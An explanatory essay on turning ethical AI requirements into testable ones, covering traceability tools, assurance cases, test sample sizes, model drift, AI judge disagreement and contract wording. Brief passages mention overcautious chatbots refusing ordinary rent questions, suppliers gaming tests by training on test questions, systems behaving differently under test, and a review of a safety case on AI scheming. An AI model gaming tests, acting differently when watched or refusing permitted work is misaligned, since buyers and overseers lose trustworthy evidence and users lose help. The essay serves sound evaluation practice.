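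4. The team runs its usual test tools, and the program turns each result into a dated record with a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.
5. The program combines the records. Any fail makes the overall verdict a fail. Otherwise, any inconclusive record makes it inconclusive, and so does having no records at all.

In the image-diagnosis example, suppose that the tests pass and the proof succeeds.

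| Requirement | Tier | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give no diagnosis when image quality is outside the operating conditions | 1 | None of its own | Inconclusive |
| Withhold the diagnosis from blurred images | 2 | Test | Pass |
| Keep the blur score above the threshold despite small pixel changes | 2 | Formal proof | Pass |
| Show the clinician that the service has abstained | 1 | Test of the web interface | Pass |

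A requirement's verdict does not carry over to the requirement named in its `derives_from` link, so the first requirement is still untested and the overall verdict remains inconclusive. The last requirement has no tier 2 version because it already describes something a tester can check.

The program can create `verifies` links automatically by searching the code for requirement identifiers. People must still write the links from user needs to technical requirements, and most of the ethical judgement goes into these links. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research network, likewise describes linking principles to measurable factors as a human task "to be done on a case-by-case basis".

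The verdicts also need checking, because in the version that Arief and colleagues tested, the add-ons for two popular machine-learning libraries recorded a pass by default without evaluating the acceptance criteria. Teams had to supply the evaluation logic themselves.

### What a wording checker catches

Arief and colleagues tested the wording rules by inserting four kinds of defect into each of the 36 requirements they had written for VNVSPEC itself.

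| Planted defect | Caught | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "where possible and as appropriate" | 36 of 36 | "As appropriate" is on the checker's list |
| Removing the acceptance criteria | 36 of 36 | The checker looks for an empty field |
| Adding "fast and user-friendly" | 17 of 36 | The checker objected to "and" |
| Adding a second "shall" clause | 0 of 36 | The checker looks only for "and" and "or" |

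The checker caught vague wording 17 times by accident, since neither "fast" nor "user-friendly" was on the list. It missed the other 19 because those requirements already contained "and" or "or", and it reports that problem only once per requirement. A simple search for a second "shall" would have caught 33 of the 36 double requirements.

These results show which patterns the checker detects, and Arief and colleagues recommend it only as a low-effort first filter. They did not compare it with a language model, which would probably flag "user-friendly" as vague. A team could add "ethical" and "responsible" to the checker's list in a minute. That would stop a drafter from leaving the words in a requirement, but it wouldn't show whether the replacement measured the right thing.

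### From a link to an argument

The matrix links T1 to E1, but it has no column explaining why passing T1 is evidence that the tool is equitable. An assurance case supplies that reasoning in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. The safety cases for automated vehicles are one kind. Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988.

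Many engineers draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) calls it the most used graphical notation for them. A GSN diagram starts with a goal, a claim that could be true or false, and branches down to evidence.

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics. Its reusable template, PRAISE, uses four principles from medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, and respect for human autonomy. Transparency supports all four. Justice comes first because the template's top claim depends on sharing benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy equitably among the people affected.

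The Alan Turing Institute and York's Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform is an open-source tool for building such cases. Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, apply it to software that predicts which people with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. A fragment for that software, with PRAISE at the top and TEA's claims about fairness below, could look like this:

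| GSN element | Job | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | States the main claim | Using the software to advise clinicians will be ethically acceptable in these clinics |
| Context | Fixes the meaning of terms | "Ethically acceptable" means that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to use it |
| Strategy | Explains how smaller claims support the goal | Show that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are equitable |
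| Sub-goal | States a narrower claim | The software does not discriminate against patients |
| Sub-goal | Narrows it further | It does not discriminate against marginalised groups of patients |
| Solution | Points to the evidence | Error rates for each group |

The definition in the context row relies on "reasonably", which no test can settle. Porter and colleagues mean that nobody who is looking for terms others could also accept would have good grounds to object, even if some people still do. A reviewer can still ask which group would object and why.

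TEA also calls for evidence from the whole life of a system, such as meeting records to support a claim that a suitably diverse team designed it. This evidence can help reveal problems that a final test would miss. The developers of the blood pressure software selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records for training and testing. If the other 434,000 came mostly from people who rarely see a doctor, equal error rates on the selected records would be little evidence of how well the software works for those people. A claim about how the team chose the data would give reviewers a reason to check whether the selection underrepresented them.

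### Ethics assurance in use

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports the first trial of PRAISE on a real system, Dora. This automated assistant phones patients, for instance after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Twelve trusts in Britain's National Health Service had commissioned it. In a review of 1,015 calls, 742 patients answered and finished the conversation, and 445 of them then needed no appointment.

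Over four workshops, the team found it had examined risks to patients much more thoroughly than risks to clinicians. If Dora handles the easy cases, clinicians may see only difficult ones and burn out sooner. They also have little say in whether their hospital uses Dora, but could be blamed for its mistakes. The team proposed changes such as letting patients choose a human caller and making clear who is responsible for what. A drafter could turn both into testable requirements.

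The workshops did not settle what counts as an "undue" limit on autonomy or an "unjustified" harm. The team also found no common scale for comparing values such as a patient's health and a clinician's professional skills. Three of the paper's six authors worked for Dora's developer, and the team left patient representatives and regulators for later workshops, which is a serious gap in an argument about what affected people could reasonably reject.

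Other teams have tried TEA in several fields. *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* (Burr, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) includes case studies from the British Antarctic Survey and a project on virtual models of the heart and circulation. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* covers products such as wellness apps. Case studies can show that people can use a method, but not that it leads to better decisions than another method would.

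### When a link exists but isn't justified

Azarang distinguishes traceability from justifiability. A release is justifiable if the evidence available at the time was good enough to permit it, so a check for justifiability can refuse a release. A check that a link exists can't. Azarang sets four conditions, which the hospital could apply before installing the triage tool:

| Condition | What the hospital checks |
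|---|---|
| Same software | The package it tested is the package it will install |
| Same behaviour | The model version, instructions, data sources and settings also match |
| Matching evidence | The results came from this combination, not an earlier one |
| Valid approval | An authorised person approved this combination, in the right order relative to the evidence |

In the case that prompted the paper, an automated process approved an AI release with 14 evidence records, none of which identified what the team had tested. One other identifier remained, but it referred to a slot that two different releases shared.

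The usual tools make such failures easy. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for building software or running AI models. By default, none recorded a digest of everything that shapes a system's behaviour. A digest is a fingerprint calculated from the contents, so it changes when they do. Of the 27 platforms for AI models and agents, 16 recorded a version name or number, but that label can stay the same when the thing it refers to changes. The survey covers what platforms document, so a careful team could still have built its own record.

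These conditions ensure that the evidence belongs to the system, but not that it supports the value. Suppose the hospital fills the gap in its matrix by inspecting 200 patient files for E4. Every test now passes, and the hospital starts using the tool.

| Requirement | Result | What the hospital learns later |
|---|---|---|
| E1. Language groups | Pass, at most 4% underrated | The clinical panel had missed the same patients as the tool |
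| E2. Age groups | Pass, at most 3% underrated | The supplier had retrained the model after the test |
| E3. Missing symptoms | Pass, 500 of 500 | Many real records contain a mistranslated symptom, not a missing one |
| E4. Questionnaires | Pass, 200 of 200 files record an offer | Some staff ticked the box without offering one |

The first row alone could make the tool inequitable. In one minority-language group, the tool underrated 40 of the 1,000 cases that the panel called urgent. Follow-up of the group's other patients finds 70 more urgent cases that both the panel and the tool had underrated, so the true rate is 110 out of 1,070, or about 10%. Among speakers of the main language, the tool underrated 30 of 1,000 and follow-up finds only 5 more, for a rate of about 3.5%.

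Checking Azarang's conditions would have caught the retrained model. Finding the other three problems required looking beyond the test records, at what happened to patients or what staff did.

### Keeping the links honest

A link becomes stale when one end changes and nobody reviews the other. If the hospital tightens E1 from 5% to 3%, T1's result of 4% becomes a failure, but the matrix will still show a pass until somebody updates it. *ACCESS* (2024) cites research in which engineers tracked the effects of changes on assurance cases mostly by hand, sometimes with no trace information.

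Change alerts are the obvious remedy. Doorstop, another open-source tool, marks a link as suspect when the requirement above it changes, but VNVSPEC doesn't yet do this. When VNVSPEC compares two reports, it also doesn't flag a test that used to pass and is now inconclusive, perhaps because an upgrade caused the test software to skip it.

Evidence in VNVSPEC never expires either, and Arief and colleagues leave an age limit to future work. An expiry date would make the hospital repeat T1 as its patients change, but it's a crude guard against retraining. Retraining makes earlier results useless, and the supplier might do it a day after the test or not for a year. The hospital therefore needs both an expiry date and an alert for new versions of the model.

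Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which can change without notice. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) propose that suppliers use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that an approved model produced a particular result without revealing the model. This would make it harder to cheat as Volkswagen did in its emissions scandal, when its cars behaved differently during tests, but it wouldn't show that the approved model was fair.

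A harder problem is that people sometimes gather evidence only to confirm what they already want to claim. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes organisations that run benchmarks and produce documents to show that nothing has gone wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) concedes that a team could use an ethics case to cover up an unethical project, but replies that an exposed argument is easier to attack. That reply holds only if somebody outside the project sees the argument and has a reason to attack it.

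One remedy is to write the doubts into the case. An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence, according to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024). *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a format for managing defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety case. The hospital could have written "The panel may miss the same patients as the tool" beside T1, with a plan to follow up 500 patients whom both considered non-urgent.

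Independent reviewers can look for doubts that the project team overlooked or preferred not to record. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers asked whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, and judged that the broader claims had weak support. By this standard, T1 is weak evidence of equity, because the tool would have passed whether or not the panel shared its mistakes.

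### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

Nobody has good evidence for or against the value of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence base "poor". It consists largely of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of big projects that amount to "little more than detailed anecdotes". The admission is notable because Habli helped to create PRAISE.

The same paper explains why better evidence is scarce. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manager will pay to develop the same system twice for comparison. Alternatives, such as detailed standards for a single industry, mostly lack good evidence too. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to study whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in which settings. Many practitioners like safety cases, but engineers who have spent months writing one may well overestimate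 its value.

Attempts to express confidence in an argument as a number have the same weakness. NASA found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. A case that reports "92% confidence" that a tool is equitable may therefore be less informative than one that lists the three biggest doubts about that claim.

Companies could at least compare their documents with what happens in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of 20 organisations that reported on how they manage AI risks. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

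If an assurance case helps, it also matters how. Bloomfield (2025), who helped to develop the method, asks whether people produce good cases because they struggle with them or despite the struggle. If engineers come to understand their system through that struggle, a team that has a language model write its case will get the document without the understanding. Researchers could study part of this without building anything twice, by giving reviewers the same evidence with and without a structured argument, planting a flaw such as T1's panel, and counting how many reviewers find it.

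## When a requirement is too vague to pass or fail

Even if every value is linked to evidence, a tester can't use those links without knowing what would count as a failure. Suppose a city council is buying a chatbot to advise tenants about repairs, rent arrears and eviction. Its draft contract has five clauses, and each lacks something different.

| Clause | What is missing | What the tester can't tell |
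|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot shall have an appropriate level of accuracy" | A threshold | Whether 93% is a pass |
| "The chatbot shall minimise bias" | A reference group | Which tenants to compare with which |
| "The chatbot shall recognise tenants at risk of eviction" | Operating conditions | Whether messages in Polish count |
| "The chatbot shall respond ethically to distressed tenants" | An agreed judge of a correct answer | Whose opinion settles the matter |
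| "The chatbot shall be trustworthy, as shown by the supplier's ethics policy" | Evidence of behaviour | Whether the chatbot does what the policy describes |

The EU AI Act's "appropriate level" of accuracy and Directive 3000.09's "appropriate levels of human judgment" both have the first defect. The problem with the fifth clause is the easiest to overlook because the clause gives a clear pass or fail, yet the chatbot could tell a tenant to skip a court hearing and still pass.

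Vague requirements seem to be common. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 159 studies and reported that projects either omit responsible-AI requirements or mostly state them as high-level objectives.

The council can make the first three clauses testable by specifying a number, the groups to compare and a list of languages, but someone then has to pay for the test.

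### What a threshold costs to test

Suppose the council requires the chatbot to give dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of conversations about eviction. Testers run 100 conversations and find no dangerous advice. This is weak evidence that the chatbot meets the requirement, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of giving none in 100.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the trials are independent. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the testers need enough trials that a chatbot with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

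0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials with no failures. When the failure rate p is small, the formula simplifies to about 3/p. Conversely, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
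| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

The first three figures appear in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), and the last in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). Kaur compared these requirements with eight sets of test questions for AI models, most of them safety tests. Seven were large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, but even the largest, with 2,100 questions, was too small to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model that gave a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would get a perfect score 59% of the time on one widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. Kaur concludes that such tests are informative about common failures and that developers should state which failure rates their results rule out.

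Requiring a perfect run also rejects many good products. A chatbot that fails 1 time in 1,000, a tenth of the rate the council allows, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. The council could instead allow up to one failure in 473 trials, which would give the same 95% confidence but reject this chatbot only about 8% of the time.

The calculation can also mislead the council in several ways:

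- **The trials may not be independent.** Testers might write 12 stories about eviction and reword each one 25 times, which makes 300 conversations. If the results within a story are even slightly correlated (a correlation of 0.1), a standard correction that Kaur uses divides 300 by 3.4. The testers then have the equivalent of about 88 trials, which rule out only a failure rate above about 3.4%.
- **The testers may miss failures.** If they notice only half of the dangerous answers, 299 apparently clean trials show that the true rate is below about 2%.
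- **The supplier may try again.** As with retrained medical software, one attempt may pass by luck. A chatbot with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance each time.
- **The conditions may differ.** A clean run in English puts no limit on the failure rate in Polish.

### Rare and serious harms

Some failures are so serious that a 1% failure rate is far too high. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 comes from a tenant who faces eviction the next morning, and the council wants the chatbot to fail such a tenant in fewer than one in a million of all its conversations. Testers who sampled ordinary conversations would need about 3 million of them to check this.

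They could stage the emergency instead. The chatbot meets the target if it fails in fewer than 1% of next-morning evictions and these make up one conversation in 10,000. Showing a failure rate that low takes 299 staged conversations. The result depends on the council's estimate of how common these cases are, and on whether the staged tenants write like real ones. The Department of Defense similarly says that when military AI must handle very rare events, a statistically representative data set isn't enough and may even be counterproductive.

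*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines sampling with formal proof, which can also reduce the number of trials. If engineers prove that a program works on all but a millionth of its expected inputs, they need only about 3,000 clean trials on the rest to show a failure rate below one in a billion. This could work for the code that calculates how many days a tenant has left to appeal. It wouldn't work for "good advice", because a proof needs a formal definition and "good advice" doesn't have one.

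Testers also worry about failures nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop looking for them. Testers draw inputs at random and keep updating an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a failure they haven't seen before. They stop when the bound falls below an agreed limit. Unlike the rule of three, this bound is designed to hold whenever they stop. But it limits only how likely a new failure is, not how serious, so a remaining failure could still cause a family to lose its home.

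### Models that change before the test ends

If the council's experts can check 500 conversations a day, 29,956 trials will take 60 days. Suppose the provider replaces the underlying model after day 40. The experts' first 20,000 results are then for a model no longer in use. The 10,000 they can collect in the remaining 20 days can only rule out a failure rate above 0.03%, but the council wanted to rule out a rate above 0.01%.

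Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how much such changes matter. The study asked models from five providers whether, and how much, to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, one OpenAI model, still available under the same name, showed a preference for founders from elite universities that was about a fifth smaller, and it no longer preferred French names over White American ones. The overall pattern had changed by more than chance would explain, though no single change was conclusive by Facchini's stricter test.

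Replacing a model can also shift a bias to an outcome that the old test doesn't measure. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the newer one funded them 33 points more often. But among the founders who got money, the gap in the average amount fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. If the requirement had limited only the gap in amounts, the newer model would have counted as an improvement.

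Facchini also read the policies and contracts of these providers and a hosting company. The notice they promised before retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In the two cases where Facchini could compare a promise with what happened, customers got three months' notice instead of six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to its successor. Google announced the change in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

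A buyer can avoid most of this by running an open-weight model on its own servers, where only the buyer can change it. Otherwise, the contract should require the supplier to record the model version with every answer and to pay for a new test when the version changes. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), testers can often reuse task definitions and scoring procedures after an update, but claims about a model's outputs need new evidence if the model has changed materially.

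### When judges apply a value term

Adding a number to the clause about responding "ethically" can't make it testable until somebody decides which responses are ethical. AI companies face the same problem with their specifications, the documents that describe how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (October 2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested how clear such documents are.

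The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one, a user asks about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, which sets social equity against business interests. In some versions, the user strongly favoured one side. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, of which they focused on about 300,000 distinct ones.

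Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. One of them, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote a scoring guide for each request, which the team used to rate the answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

The team then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, the only detailed one public at the time. All five broke it at once in 0.7% of the scenarios where they answered similarly and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five different answers all fail, there may be no answer that passes. For example, under the specification, models should assume that users mean well and also avoid helping with harm, but some requests make it very hard to do both.

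Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) acted as judges, and they often disagreed too. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. The answer complied and contained no false statements. o3 passed the answer, but Claude failed it because it judged that leaving out well-established theories was not factually reliable. Both readings are defensible, and the specification doesn't settle which is right.

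Claude found a problem with 48% of the 5,000 answers, Gemini with 37% and o3 with 36%. Under a contract that allowed problems in at most 40% of answers, the models being tested would have failed with Claude as the judge and passed with Gemini or o3.

The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so ordinary conversations would produce less disagreement. The models are also more than a year old. But a newer judge would still have to choose between the two readings of the curriculum answer.

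### How to read an agreement score

Zhang and colleagues' judges agreed with each other about 72% of the time. To interpret a figure like this, a buyer needs to know how often the judges would agree by luck. Suppose two housing advisers each mark the same 100 answers as ethical or unethical. Here are two possible sets of answers:

| | Mostly good answers | Half good, half bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both advisers pass the answer | 91 | 46 |
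| Both fail it | 1 | 46 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

In the first set, each adviser passes 95 answers. Two people who passed 95% of answers at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so 92% is hardly better than luck. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieve:

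kappa = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the first set, nine answers drew an objection from at least one adviser, and the advisers agreed about only one of those nine. So the council has learned almost nothing about whether the advisers can recognise an unethical answer. It should test them on a set with plenty of bad answers.

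In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI judges checked whether research plans were free of ethical problems. They agreed more than 90% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was below 0.25, mainly because most of the plans were sound. Zhang and colleagues' judges found problems with 40% of answers on average, so they would agree 52% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 72% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.42. The team calls this moderate.

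In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three human experts rated AI answers about mental health. They agreed least about "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", where their Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, meaning that they disagreed more than chance would produce. The experts had different views about what an AI should do for someone in distress, so when one gave a high score, others tended to give a low one. More training in the same scoring guide probably wouldn't fix this, because somebody has to choose between the views first.

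Experts can agree on a value term, though. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gave two experts a detailed guide to neutrality and asked for a yes or no on each answer. They reached an alpha of 0.72, above the 0.67 that researchers often treat as the minimum for relying on the data. When they sorted answers into three categories of political lean, alpha was 0.65. The tasks are too different from those in the mental health study for a fair comparison, but the result suggests that a precise guide and a simple question help experts agree. Even perfect agreement wouldn't establish construct validity, because judges can make the same mistake.

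### The case for leaving the word open

Lawmakers faced this choice long before software buyers did. Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as "drive at no more than 50 km/h", from standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". (These aren't the technical standards that engineers follow.) Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or other authority decides what a standard requires afterwards.

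Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, while standards usually cost more to use, because the judge and everyone who wants to comply have to interpret them. A rule is therefore a better investment when the same question comes up often. If researching and agreeing a rule about distressed tenants would cost the council £40,000, and settling each dispute without one would cost £2,000, the rule would pay for itself after 20 disputes.

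A precise rule can also give the wrong result in individual cases. Suppose the chatbot must refer every tenant with a court hearing within seven days to a human adviser. It wouldn't have to refer a confused tenant whose hearing is in eight days, but it would have to refer a tenant with an earlier hearing who already has a good lawyer. A duty to take "reasonable care" could handle both cases correctly.

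Open wording also covers cases that nobody foresaw. Lu and colleagues argue in their roadmap that AI systems can't be fully specified because they act with some independence. In their later catalogue, they say that principles allow interpretations that suit the context and don't depend on a particular technology. If the supplier adds a voice service next year, "reasonable care" will apply to it immediately, while a rule about written messages won't.

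The third argument for an open standard is that people can game a rule, for example by training the chatbot on the test questions. With an open standard, the council can object to a trick it didn't think to ban. But keeping the test questions secret gives much of the same protection without giving up the threshold. Suppliers can also game open wording. A supplier knows better than the council what extra care would cost, so it can exaggerate the cost and call its current level of care "reasonable".

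Another disadvantage of standards, Kaplow points out, is that people are less likely to comply when they can't easily find out what the law requires. A supplier that has to guess what "ethically" means may do too little for distressed tenants, or restrict the chatbot so much that it won't answer questions about rent.

Open wording makes sense for unusual or hard-to-predict situations, as long as somebody can interpret it while the system is in use. It is a poor basis for an acceptance test, because the supplier has to finish the product before finding out what the wording meant.

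### What has to replace the number

If a contract keeps a vague word such as "responsible", it needs to name a person who decides what that word requires. That person shouldn't work for the supplier. For the chatbot, it might be an experienced adviser from a tenants' charity, with a deadline for each decision and the power to make the supplier fix a problem.

That person should give written reasons that are specific enough to help the supplier improve the chatbot. Instead of "Not ethical", they could write "It told a tenant in tears to fill in a form before it mentioned the emergency phone line".

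The judge should also treat past decisions as precedents, and decide similar cases the same way or explain why not. After a dozen decisions about tenants in tears, the council may find that every acceptable answer gave the emergency number first. It can then make that a rule and test for it, leaving the judge to concentrate on new problems.

Finally, somebody has to look for cases beyond the complaints, because tenants who took bad advice without realising it won't complain. The council could send the judge 50 random conversations a month. The council also needs to know when its earlier evidence stops applying. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that lists, for each piece of evidence, the exact configuration and conditions it covers, its owner, a review date and the changes that would invalidate it. After a small change, a person might only need to confirm that the evidence still holds, while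 a larger change would require a new test.

### A procedure for buyers

A buyer who finds a vague clause in a draft contract has four options, which are worth trying in this order:

1. **Define it.** Write down the measure, the threshold and the conditions, then check that the test is affordable. "Minimise bias" could become a limit of 3 percentage points on the difference between the shares of eviction cases that the chatbot misses in Polish and in English. With 1,000 cases in each language and a miss rate of about 10%, chance alone could shift the measured difference by 2.6 points either way, so the council should plan for several thousand.
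2. **Delegate it to a named judge.** Use this for "respond ethically", where no number captures what the council wants. Before signing, ask the judge and a second expert to mark the same 100 answers separately, including plenty of bad ones. If they agree little more than chance would predict, they need a clearer guide, or the council has to choose between their views.
3. **Turn it into a process duty, and label it as one.** "Trustworthy, as shown by the supplier's ethics policy" could become a duty to have two housing lawyers review 200 random conversations a month and report every error within ten days. The contract should state that meeting this duty doesn't show that the advice is sound. Otherwise, somebody will eventually present the lawyers' reports as proof that it is.
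4. **Delete it.** If nobody can define the clause, judge it or name a useful activity, remove it from the requirements.

An untestable clause doesn't protect tenants, and it may discourage the council from writing one that would. People will still be reluctant to delete a word like "responsible", because doing so can look like a lack of concern for tenants. If the council wants to keep the word as a statement of purpose, it can move it to the contract's introduction, where nobody will mistake it for a requirement.
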